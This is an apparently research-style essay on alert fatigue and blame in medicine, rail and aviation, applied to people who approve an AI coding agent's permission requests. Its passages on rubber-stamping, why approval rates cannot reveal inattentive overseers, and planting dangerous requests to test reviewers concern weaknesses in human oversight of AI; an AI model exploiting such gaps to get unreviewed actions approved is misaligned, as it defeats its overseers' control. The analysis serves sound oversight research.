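Becoming less responsive after too many alerts is usually called "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians might have too many alerts to sort through at once, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen for months.

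The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, such as one about a vaccine or screening test, for each additional reminder they received per visit. They also accepted fewer if more of their reminders were repeats about the same patient. But when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance didn't decline over the following months. The number and repetitiveness of alerts seem to matter more than how long they have been in use. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

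The main finding comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in ways the records don't capture. The study's drug alerts can't resolve this, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline. An earlier review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but it compared results across studies, so other differences between hospitals could have hidden a relationship.

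Stronger evidence comes from bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was required for 87.1% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward. Nurses took longer to respond when the same patient's monitor had produced more such alarms in the previous two hours.

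The analysis compared alarms handled by the same nurse, so the result isn't just due to slower nurses having patients with more alarms. However, the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the patients were. Slowing down may also be reasonable, since a monitor that has given eighty needless alarms will probably give another, but it delays the response when an alarm is real. On the ward, nurses outside the room took a median of 9.8 minutes to respond to alarms that could have signalled an emergency.

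Clinicians do pay attention to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a much narrower alert, which warns that a patient's genes may make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts between 2020 and 2024, and the rate did not change significantly over that period. They overrode about 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% otherwise. Earlier use is relevant, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe, and the override rates would not have differed so much if clinicians had stopped reading the alerts.

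### Distrust and fear of blame

Doctors who have learned that the software is usually wrong have a reason to override its alerts, but the software logs every override, which gives doctors who worry about lawsuits a reason to heed the alerts. Clinicians in many hospitals override more than 80% of alerts, so distrust and lack of time must usually outweigh any fear of blame.

Clinicians' fear of being sued for overriding an alert may be weak because overrides rarely lead to court. For their 2012 law article *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, Ridgely and Greenberg searched a national database of jury verdicts and settlements for drug interactions. They found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against doctors based on a drug interaction, while a search for medical malpractice returned more than 10,000 results. They didn't know how complete the data were, and electronic logs of ignored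 warnings have become much more common since.

In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment or had little to do with their role. Some said useless alerts didn't tire them, because they had stopped relying on them.

Fear of blame could influence what clinicians write when they override an alert. "Will monitor" may describe a real plan, or the clinician may have written it to look responsible if something goes wrong. A hospital could tell the difference by checking whether the monitoring took place.

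### How fear of liability could make alerts worse

Blame may have more influence on the companies that supply the alerts. According to Ridgely and Greenberg, vendors include almost every interaction in their lists because their lawyers warn that they could be sued over a missing one. Their contracts also prevent hospitals from changing each warning's severity rating. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* (2011), by Kesselheim and colleagues, likewise reports that vendors limit changes because they fear liability if a deleted warning could have prevented an injury.

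Alert overrides and lawsuits could reinforce each other. Vendors keep weak alerts to protect themselves from lawsuits, and doctors respond by overriding more alerts. Eventually a doctor overrides a correct alert and a patient is harmed. The log of the override makes the doctor easy to blame, and the lawsuit gives vendors another reason to keep every warning. Ridgely and Greenberg call the doctor's position a "Catch-22" because nobody could pay attention to all the warnings, yet the system keeps evidence that the doctor ignored them.

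Researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others. The claim that fear of liability keeps weak alerts in place rests on reports of what vendors and their lawyers think. It is plausible, but neither article measures how much shorter the alert lists would be without that fear. Ridgely and Greenberg also mention that experts on a project to draw up a shorter list struggled to agree on which warnings to drop, so some weak alerts might remain even if nobody could sue.

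The next steps have better support. Ancker and colleagues' results, like those from the children's hospital, suggest that clinicians become less responsive as they receive more uninformative alerts, although neither study was an experiment. The reviews of overridden alerts show that clinicians dismiss some true warnings and that patients are sometimes harmed.

Real cases are rare, so most of the evidence that the doctor then gets the blame comes from the mock-jury studies of radiologists. Neither article contains direct evidence for the last step in the cycle, in which a lawsuit against a doctor leads vendors to add or keep warnings.

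Vendors may also be overestimating their risk of being sued. Kesselheim and colleagues conclude that a shorter, better-targeted list of warnings would not carry a high risk of litigation. When Ridgely and Greenberg wrote, no court had applied product liability standards to software, and they point out that a patient's lawyer could argue that too many useless warnings are a design defect. They suggest that professional societies endorse a list of important drug interactions. Courts judge doctors by what competent colleagues do, so a widely accepted list would probably become part of that standard and make it harder to sue over a missing minor warning.

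### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered a sedative called Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was claustrophobic and needed a scan. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to an automated medicine cabinet and typed "VE". The search found nothing because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught then used an override, which unlocked many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. The cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Vaught missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap that read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". She gave Murphey the drug and left her alone, and Murphey died.

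This override bypassed a restriction on which drugs the cabinet would release, not an interaction alert, but learned distrust probably played a part here too. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former Vanderbilt nurse testified for the prosecution that all the hospital's nurses were facing delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get around them. Vaught said that caring for Murphey had taken at least 20 overrides in three days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*. When a cabinet would not release a prescribed drug, a nurse in that position would expect a malfunction.

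Vaught reported the mistake at once. Vanderbilt fired her, did not make the legally required report to regulators, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. The state health department first closed Vaught's case without action, but reversed that decision and revoked her licence after an anonymous tip led to a criminal investigation. An investigator testified that the department believed the hospital carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", but nobody punished the hospital. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and of neglecting an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation.

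Prosecutors called the override reckless and based the original charge of reckless homicide partly on it. The override seems to be the weakest reason to blame Vaught, because her colleagues were doing the same thing. Failing to read the drug's label before injecting it and leaving the patient unobserved are much stronger reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death* (2026) quotes a former classmate who plans to defend nurses in similar cases but would still have fired Vaught.

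If a court treats a routine override as reckless, being careful can't protect people who supervise a machine and have to override it every day, so they can only slow down or stop.

### What changed after the verdict

In its *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, the American Nurses Association objected to "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". Many nurses expected colleagues to become more cautious about overrides and less willing to report errors, but the evidence that this happened is mostly opinion.

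In *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. One said, "I would definitely be more cautious about overriding anything." Some would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if waiting for a written order delayed treatment. That may be defensive practice, but misheard orders also cause errors. The nurses expected others to report fewer mistakes, and several described being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over minor errors that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them.

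These interviews give a good idea of how blame could spread to people who had no part in the incident. They can't show how many nurses changed their behavior, or whether these eight did what they said. The study recruited through posters and personal contacts, which probably attracted nurses with strong feelings about the case.

Fear of blame was also common before the trial. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) cites a 2021 opinion survey of 191,977 hospital staff, in which more than 45% felt their mistakes were held against them. In the 2024 survey, 64% said leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The surveys worded their questions differently, so they can't show whether attitudes improved or worsened.

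Counts of incident reports don't show a clear effect either. A year after the verdict, executives at two large health systems, Hackensack Meridian and Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's Hospital Review that staff were reporting more errors (*What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*). But the pressure of COVID-19 had eased, and Hackensack had made its reporting system easier to use. The executives also had a reason to present their hospitals as places where staff felt safe.

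Pennsylvania requires hospitals and some other facilities to report incidents, so its totals depend less on what executives choose to share. Kepner and Jones (2022) analysed 288,882 reports in *Patient safety trends in 2021*. The total fell by 11% to 256,679 in 2022, the year of the verdict (*Patient safety trends in 2022*, 2023). It then rose to 287,997 in 2023 (Kepner and Jones, *Patient Safety Trends in 2023*, 2024) and 315,418 in 2024 (Kepner and Jones, *Patient Safety Trends in 2024*, 2025).

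This evidence does not establish that Vaught's conviction caused the dip. The trial took place in another state and nearly three months into the year, and yearly totals also depend on how many patients hospitals treat and how much time staff have for paperwork. If the verdict discouraged reporting in Pennsylvania, the effect on the total had disappeared by the following year.

None of these figures shows whether nurses overrode cabinets less often, but researchers could check the cabinets' logs. In 2024, Kentucky gave healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional errors. Researchers could compare overrides and error reports there with those in neighbouring states, before and after the change. This would test only the effect of protection from prosecution, because Kentucky hospitals can still fire people.

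The clearest changes were to the drug cabinets. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found at least seven more cases since Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which hospital staff typed three or fewer letters and took out the wrong drug. One, weeks after the arrest, involved the same two drugs as Vaught's case. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, had again called for cabinets to require five letters. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added this as an option in 2020, and its competitor BD made it standard in 2022.

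The new search can slow nurses down. One nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for an anti-inflammatory drug because she had left out a hyphen. But the search removes a cause of the error, while another warning would have relied on nurses to read it. In this case, the publicity around blame led to a better design, the opposite of what the liability loop predicts.

The prosecution arguably helped by putting the details of the error on the public record. Vanderbilt had kept the error from regulators and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing it. But the anonymous tip exposed the error, and a public investigation could have revealed the same design flaw without convicting the nurse. The manufacturers also committed to changing their cabinets well before the verdict.

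### When the alert comes from AI

AI could make alerts more accurate, but clinicians might not immediately trust them more. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 10% to 1%, there would be 99 false alerts and 72 true ones. Dismissing nearly all alerts would then be dangerous, though it was defensible before. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, warns that habitual overriding can lead clinicians to miss true alerts. A hospital that installs a better system may therefore have to show staff how often the new alerts are right.

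Predictions are harder to check than drug alerts. A doctor can look up whether two drugs interact, but an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may predict something that hasn't happened yet. If the doctor treats the patient and no sepsis develops, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Clinicians therefore have little chance to learn which alerts to trust.

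Clinicians may see even an accurate alert as a burden. In *Aligning incentives*, Li, Navathe and Zhang (2025) give the example of an AI that flags a pregnant patient as at risk of depression. If the obstetrician has nowhere to refer the patient, the alert mainly creates a record that someone knew about the risk. Li and colleagues think this could make clinicians hesitate to act on the alert, and recommend pairing such alerts with staff or services that can follow them up. They also note that AI could protect clinicians by catching risks they would have missed. The article is a commentary without data, so both effects remain possibilities.

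Research on medical images, including the studies Sánchez reviewed, suggests that wrong AI suggestions mislead doctors who are reading scans, which is the opposite problem to alert fatigue. The difference may come from what the clinician already knows. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has made a decision and often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't take into account. Someone reading an ambiguous scan is still deciding and may have little reason to doubt a system that is usually right. If so, whether clinicians accept or dismiss wrong AI alerts will depend on when the alert arrives and how accurate the system has been.

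A coding agent's permission requests are more like drug alerts. They interrupt an engineer who wants to keep working, and nearly all of them are harmless. Alert fatigue may be one reason refusals fell during Anthropic's test. Ancker and colleagues' findings suggest that asking less often and not repeating the same request would help people notice dangerous requests. But an AI company that stops asking about a type of command can no longer say that the user approved it, so it has much the same reason to keep asking as vendors have to keep their weakest warnings.

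## Withdrawal and distraction after blame

Blame can make overseers less engaged as well as more cautious. An engineer who expects a reprimand might spend the afternoon planning a defence instead of reading the agent's requests. Later, they might do only what the rules require, or ask to move to another team. The evidence on distraction comes mainly from a train crash in Japan, the evidence on minimal compliance comes mainly from a dispute among Brazil's air traffic controllers, and the evidence on leaving comes mainly from doctors.

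### Distraction before the Amagasaki derailment

On 25 April 2005, a commuter train entered a curve near Amagasaki, in western Japan, at about 116 km/h, well over the limit of 70 km/h. The train derailed and hit an apartment building, killing the driver and 106 passengers. The official inquiry report, the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2007), examined whether fear of punishment had distracted the driver.

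The operator, JR West, sent drivers who made mistakes to retraining that some of them saw as a penalty. This driver had already spent 18 days in retraining, over three occasions. Five days before the crash, JR West had moved another driver from the same depot to a non-driving job.

The driver made two mistakes that morning. The first was crossing a set of points at about 65 km/h instead of 40 while bringing an empty train into Takarazuka station. An automatic system applied the emergency brake, and the driver reset the system without first making the required call to the control centre. The second was overshooting the stopping point at Itami by about 72 metres, according to *福知山線列車脱線事故に係る鉄道事故調査報告書の概要*, a summary by the commission's successor, the Japan Transport Safety Board.

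After leaving Itami, the driver phoned the conductor at the back of the train and asked, in effect, for a smaller overrun in the report. The conductor replied that the train had gone quite far, then hung up to deal with a passenger demanding an apology. The driver couldn't have known about the passenger and may have taken this as a refusal. The conductor then radioed the control centre, on a channel the driver could hear, and reported an overrun of eight metres. During that conversation, the train passed the point where it should have started braking. The driver braked about 16 seconds late, or roughly half a kilometre at that speed.

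The commission concluded that the driver had been listening closely to the radio and thinking up excuses, partly for fear of more retraining. If it used its terms as the Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2023) does, it considered late braking almost certain to have caused the crash, distraction likely to have caused the late braking, and JR West's punishments a possible contributing factor. The Japan Times editorial *A corporate culture turned fatal* (2007) left out these differences in certainty and presented the driver's worry about retraining as an established cause.

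The phone call is good evidence that the driver was worried about the official record, but it can't show what the driver was thinking during the last 16 seconds. Another driver testified to having triggered an emergency brake some years earlier, given the control centre a wrong explanation and begun working out what to say about it. While doing so, this second driver braked late for the same curve and reached it at 80–85 km/h. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes the same mechanism at the same place.

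The commission thought it unlikely that the driver had deliberately taken the curve fast to make up time. About 25 seconds before the braking point, the driver had touched the brakes to stay under the line's general limit of 120 km/h. The first braking at the curve was only moderate, whereas someone deliberately taking a risk would have been alert and braked hard. The driver may also have been distracted in part by an ordinary work habit, trying to write down the radio conversation, since investigators found a red pencil in the cab and the driver's right glove was off.

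Radio conversations also distract drivers who aren't in trouble. Of 50 drivers surveyed at the same depot, 17 said that listening to the radio had made them speed or nearly speed. Time pressure is another possible explanation. The train was about 72 seconds late shortly before the crash, and 31 of 51 drivers at the depot said that delays of one to three minutes were the most stressful. Guilt about the two mistakes could also have occupied the driver's mind, even if the company had never punished anyone.

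A member of the inquiry commission leaked the draft report to JR West's president and asked for the removal of a passage unfavourable to the company, according to The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West*. Interference of this kind is more likely to have softened the findings about JR West's punishments than exaggerated them. After the leak, a review team working for the Japan Transport Safety Board went further than the commission had and called the crash a typical case of a company's problems leading an employee into error.

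The case makes it likely that expected blame can distract someone within minutes of a mistake, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The danger is greatest when people must keep working while they wait to answer for a mistake. An engineer might approve a bad script at ten o'clock, have to explain it at eleven, and need to answer the agent's requests in between. A system that waits for an answer is safer than a moving train, provided the engineer feels free to make it wait.

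### The slowdown by Brazil's air traffic controllers

On 29 September 2006, Gol Flight 1907, a Boeing 737 airliner, collided with a business jet 37,000 feet above the Amazon. All 154 people on the airliner died. The business jet was damaged but landed safely. Air traffic controllers, most of them air force sergeants, had let the two aircraft fly towards each other at the same altitude.

The controllers' software contributed to the confusion. The jet's flight plan called for a descent to 36,000 feet at Brasília, but no controller told the pilots to descend. As the jet passed the city, the software still changed the jet's assigned altitude on the screen to 36,000 feet to match the plan. Soon afterwards the jet's transponder, which reports its altitude and is needed for collision warnings, stopped transmitting. A controller who trusted the assigned altitude would have thought the two planes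 were safely separated.

Investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the automatic change as poor design that could mislead controllers. Brazil's investigators put more weight on people's actions, including the controllers' failure to act on the lost signal and the pilots' failure to notice that their transponder was off. These positions are compatible, because the lost signal was a reason for controllers to check even though the display gave them a false reason for confidence.

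About a month after the collision, controllers in Brasília began working to rule. They kept planes further apart and limited how many each controller handled at once, which delayed flights across the country by hours. In March 2007 some of them stopped work altogether and grounded most of Brazil's air traffic.

Prosecutors first charged controllers in mid-2007, after both the slowdown and the stoppage, so neither was a response to the prosecutions. A military court convicted one controller in 2010, and a civilian court convicted a different one in 2011. The controllers could already have feared prosecution in October 2006, though, because the police were investigating and the press was asking who was at fault. Following every rule to the letter would have been a sensible precaution if they thought they might have to defend each decision in court.

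Staffing and pay explain the slowdown at least as well as blame does. The air force had taken the controllers involved in the collision off duty, which left fewer people working. Controllers had long complained of low pay, too many planes and old equipment, and wanted to move from military to civilian control. As sergeants they couldn't legally strike, so working to rule was one of the few ways they could protest, and the collision had given them the public's attention. Pay and civilian control were also central to the stoppage in March. Some controllers may also have concluded from the 154 deaths that they had been handling too many planes.

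If fear of blame was the main cause, we'd expect the controllers nearest to the investigation to have slowed down most, and a pay rise to have made little difference. Without such evidence, the case only weakly supports the claim that blame causes minimal compliance. It does show that minimal compliance can be an improvement. If controllers had routinely been handling more planes than was safe, doing the job properly meant delays. An engineering team that suddenly starts reading every line of every script may likewise be protesting, protecting itself or correcting a bad habit.

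### Why rubber-stamping is hard to detect

When controllers work to rule, everyone notices the delays, but minimal compliance by an overseer of AI can be much harder to see. If the rules require only that a person approve each action, the overseer can follow them with the least effort by approving everything without reading it, which is usually called rubber-stamping.

Approval records show little about whether an engineer has withdrawn. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The table compares an attentive engineer with one who has started to skim and one who refuses 18 requests at random to look busy.

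| Engineer | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8 | 10 | 98.2% |
| Skimming | 4 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Refusing at random | 0.2 on average | 17.8 on average | 98.2% |

The skimming engineer misses three times as many dangerous requests as the attentive one, but has an approval rate only 0.4 percentage points higher. In a batch of 1,000 requests, that is four fewer refusals, and two such batches could easily differ by five or six by chance. The engineer who refuses at random has the same approval rate as the attentive one but catches almost no dangerous requests. So we can't tell from the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users whether they are reading the requests.

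Response times are only slightly better evidence. An engineer may approve a command in two seconds because they recognised it as familiar and harmless, or take two minutes because they were away from their desk.

Even if a manager could show that an engineer catches fewer errors than before, blame would be only one possible reason. Others are boredom, since long stretches of harmless requests give people little to stay alert for, and workload. An engineer with one hour to review 400 requests has nine seconds for each and may have to skim to finish.

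Rare errors can produce the same pattern in someone who is neither bored nor rushed. The engineer in the earlier example caught 80% of wrong outputs when half of all outputs were wrong, and rejected an output once an error seemed about 61% likely. If only 1% of outputs are wrong and the engineer knows this, the same suspicious-looking line of code is much more likely to be a false alarm, so it takes far stronger evidence to reach 61%. With the same motivation, sensitivity and threshold, and under the same assumptions as before, the engineer would catch only about 9% of errors.

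A better test is to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the overseer refuses. To measure the effect of blame, a company would have to run this test before and after a reprimand, and also test colleagues who weren't reprimanded.

Recent research on people who supervise AI hasn't tested whether blame leads to withdrawal or distraction. No one blamed participants and then tracked their attention in either Anthropic's test or Faas and colleagues' drone study, and neither lasted long enough to show who would have quit.

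### Who leaves after repeated claims

The threshold model predicted that blaming overseers for both kinds of mistake would make their job less attractive but would not change their decisions. Departures are easier to count than lapses in attention, and the largest study of departures followed American doctors.

Studdert, Spittal and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims*, linked a national register of malpractice payments to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They tracked 480,894 doctors aged 35 to 65 from 2008 to 2015 and counted the claims paid on each doctor's behalf since 2003. They treated doctors as having left practice if they billed Medicare one year but not the next.

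Doctors with one paid claim had 9% higher odds of leaving than doctors with none, and those with five or more had 45% higher odds. The average rate of leaving was 3.4% a year. If that was the rate for doctors without claims, the rate would be about 3.7% for those with one claim and 4.9% for those with five or more. The first increase would be hard to notice in a hospital with 100 doctors.

Studdert and colleagues report that 92.8% of doctors with five or more paid claims continued to practise. About 22% of all doctors in the study stopped at some point during it, but this doesn't mean that those with five or more claims were more likely to stay. Doctors entered that group only in the year of their fifth payment, so the 92.8% presumably covers a shorter period. They are also an unusual group, because anyone who quit after a first or second lawsuit was unlikely to reach a fifth.

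Among doctors who kept practicing, those with five or more claims treated 11% fewer Medicare patients than those with none and had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice. They were no more likely to move to another area. Studdert and colleagues worry that solo practice leaves doctors with poor records further from colleagues who could help or object. If the same happened in AI oversight, a blamed engineer would stay in the job but end up reviewing an agent's work alone.

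Blame may not have caused these changes. Paid claims are more likely than unpaid ones to involve poor care, and a doctor with five of them may lose hospital privileges or affordable insurance, so some of those who left were probably forced out. A doctor who stopped treating Medicare patients but kept others would also appear to have left. However, about 70% of claims end without payment, and the study counted doctors who had faced only unpaid claims as having no claims. If unpaid claims also lead doctors to leave, the comparison understates the effect of being accused.

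The study therefore supports a modest link between repeated claims and leaving, but gives little reason to expect many doctors to leave after a single claim. Engineers may respond differently, because they have spent less time than doctors training for one role and can often change teams without changing profession. Their response may be closer to the avoidance that many British doctors reported, such as giving up part of the job, than to retirement.

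### What inquests do to the people who give evidence

In *What Are the Experiences of Mental Health Practitioners Involved in a Coroner’s Inquest*, Tamworth, Tekin and colleagues (2024) reviewed six studies of staff who went through an inquest or another inquiry after a patient's suicide or a killing by a patient. The studies had about 640 participants, mostly psychiatrists, and all but one took place in the UK.

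An inquest establishes who died and when, where and how. It doesn't assign civil or criminal liability, so it is formally a kind of accountability without blame, but many participants still experienced it as blame. One consultant found the suicide itself upsetting but attending the coroner's court "traumatic". Another had considered leaving medicine early after a killing and the inquiry into it. Formal consequences were rare. In the two British studies of killings by patients, six of 191 psychiatrists faced legal action and referral to the regulator.

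Some staff became defensive about the findings because accepting a lesson seemed like admitting fault. Others said their team had stopped talking to each other for a time, or that colleagues had tried to shift the blame. An overseer in a team like this would lose the people they might otherwise ask about a doubtful case. A few participants described improvements, such as keeping better records or arguing harder for what a patient needed. Some found the process fairer than they had feared, especially when the coroner was clear or their employer had prepared them.

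The review is better evidence of distress than of withdrawal, because it reports thoughts of leaving but not how many people left. Five of the six studies were surveys, which people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and three of the six came from the same professional body. All the participants had also lost a patient or seen one kill someone, and there was no comparison group, so the studies can't show how much of the distress came from the inquiry. Tamworth and colleagues suggest that support from employers limits the lasting harm, but this is also a hypothesis, since well-supported staff may have had easier cases.

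## What blame does to incident reporting

After a reprimand, an engineer may stay in the job and keep reading the agent's requests but stop telling anyone about the bad ones. Aviation offers unusually direct evidence on this, because governments have changed the legal risks of reporting a near miss and officials have sometimes counted the reports before and after. Some of these changes dealt directly with blame, through prosecution or immunity from it. None involved AI, and most altered several things at once.

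### From a near miss to a repair

After refusing a destructive script, the engineer has to recognise the request as worth reporting, decide to report it and describe it accurately. Someone else then has to record the report, notice that it resembles others and get the agent changed.

*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), by a director at Denmark's aviation authority, lists factors that influence whether people report an incident, including fear of the consequences, what they hope to gain, whether they know about the reporting system and how easy it is to use. Fear can also distort the reports people do file, because a frightened reporter may leave out whatever looks bad. But it can't explain why reports go missing after people have filed them.

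The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost many reports of near-collisions in the early 1980s. The government had fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike in 1981, and the FAA cited a fall in reported near-collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never entered the FAA's database. Some hadn't reached headquarters, and nobody had investigated the others. The FAA then raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589. About 40% of the 1983 reports and half of the 1984 reports had been missing, although pilots had been willing to file them.

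### How the US Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, so reports don't go to the agency that punishes people for breaking aviation rules.

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how NASA handled reports in the early years. Staff first checked each report for evidence of a crime or an accident. If they found any, they sent it to the Justice Department or to accident investigators with the reporter's name still on it. Otherwise an analyst read it and, in about 16% of cases, tried to phone the reporter for more detail. The analyst then detached the strip with the reporter's name, returned it as proof of filing, and removed anything else that could identify the person. NASA aimed to do this within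 72 hours, so analysts had only a short time to ask questions before the report became anonymous. NASA also kept airlines' names and aircraft models out of its database.

Removing the name doesn't protect a reporter if the FAA learns of the same event from a witness, so reporters also receive limited immunity. Under the original 1976 rules, a report filed within five days could protect everyone involved in the event. In 1979 the FAA limited this protection to the person who filed. It could still record a violation, but it would not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person could prove they had reported and had no earlier violation on record.

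The immunity has never covered accidents or crimes. The FAA could still punish people for recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but only with evidence from outside their reports. Similar rules would protect an engineer who reported catching the destructive script, but not one who approved it and lost the database.

The narrower immunity was a compromise. The FAA's head had wanted to abolish immunity, and told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The chairman of the subcommittee holding the hearings replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether a report existed.

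Narrowing the immunity doesn't seem to have discouraged reporting for long. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and about 66,000 in 2022, based on monthly averages in Norman's *Whether Report?*. But air traffic has grown a great deal since the 1970s, and NASA now also processes copies of reports that controllers file under a separate programme. Rosenkrans (2012) reported that controllers filed far more reports, and more candid ones, under that programme than before.

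### What happened when the FAA offered immunity

The FAA first offered immunity for reported near-collisions in 1968. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) said that fear of punishment might be leading people to leave near-collisions unreported or describe them too vaguely. For one year, the agency promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near-collision, even if the report revealed a violation. It later extended the offer, then withdrew it at the end of 1971. According to the official chronology reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA saw no further need for immunity because later data had confirmed its first-year findings.

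The FAA's announcements and its chronology of the policy don't give the number of reports before 1968 or after 1971, so they don't allow a comparison of reporting with and without the policy. The withdrawal was also milder than it sounds, because FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still invited reports and promised that any corrective action would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature".

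A better comparison is between the FAA's next reporting programme and the NASA programme that replaced it. The FAA opened its programme in 1975 for all kinds of safety problems. It again offered immunity, this time with exceptions for accidents, crimes and recklessness. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme, partly because their members believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from the near-collision study. Eisenbraun writes that it ran for about a year "without result". NASA took over in 1976, and Billings counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter.

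The FAA had offered much the same immunity in both years, so immunity can't explain the difference. The main change was that reports no longer went to the agency that could punish the reporter. NASA's promise to remove names probably helped too, and so did aviation organisations, which had begun encouraging their members to take part. An AI company that promises not to punish honest mistakes might therefore still receive few reports if engineers have to send them to their own managers.

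### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997, a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the incident reports it had received. Airlines and other operators complained, and in 1998 the authority received only half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen. The accident investigation board also stopped sharing extra information with the authority, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, the drop is fairly good evidence that fear of exposure can stop people from reporting, even without new punishments.

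Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the law made it illegal to withhold a report, barred the authorities from disclosing one, and prohibited prosecuting people on the basis of reports they had filed. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs, and controllers had to report within 72 hours to qualify.

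Danish controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled in the first year of the new system, from 15 the year before to between 40 and 50. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives a much larger increase in total reports, from 15 to 980, but the new rules also covered many less serious events. The authority's own figures are roughly consistent with the larger total, since about 24% of its 3,617 reports in 2002, or nearly 870, concerned air traffic. Reports about flight operations, which pilots had already been filing under the old system, rose by more than 75%.

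Protection from punishment may not explain even the tripling, because the same law made it an offence not to report. The company that runs Denmark's air traffic control also briefed its controllers, set up a department with six investigators, and began telling people who filed reports what it had found. The Danish case shows that a package of reforms can produce many more reports, but not how much of the increase came from reducing blame.

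### The Dutch prosecution

The closest thing to a test of the effect of blame alone began at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 10 December 1998. A Delta Air Lines jet was speeding up for take-off in poor visibility when its pilots saw another airliner being towed across the runway. They stopped in time, and nobody was hurt.

According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a trainee controller had cleared the jet for take-off, believing that the towed plane had finished crossing. An assistant with no screen that could show the ground radar had passed on a mistaken interpretation of the towed plane's position. The trainee's coach was also supervising the tower, and a newly installed panel had ambiguous labels. The air traffic control company, LVNL, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about the system rather than the individuals.

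Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged all three controllers. In 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each. In 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment, and acknowledged that the tower's equipment had been "less than optimal".

Incident reports from controllers fell by half during the proceedings. Moxon, in Flight International, attributes the same figure to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and quotes LVNL's head as saying "We are still suffering because of it". LVNL (2024) says that reports "tumbled" after the convictions and calls this one of the few documented cases of its kind among air traffic control providers. An aviation worker interviewed for *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) recalled what appears to be the same case and said reporting had "simply stopped",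 but dated the incident to 1989.

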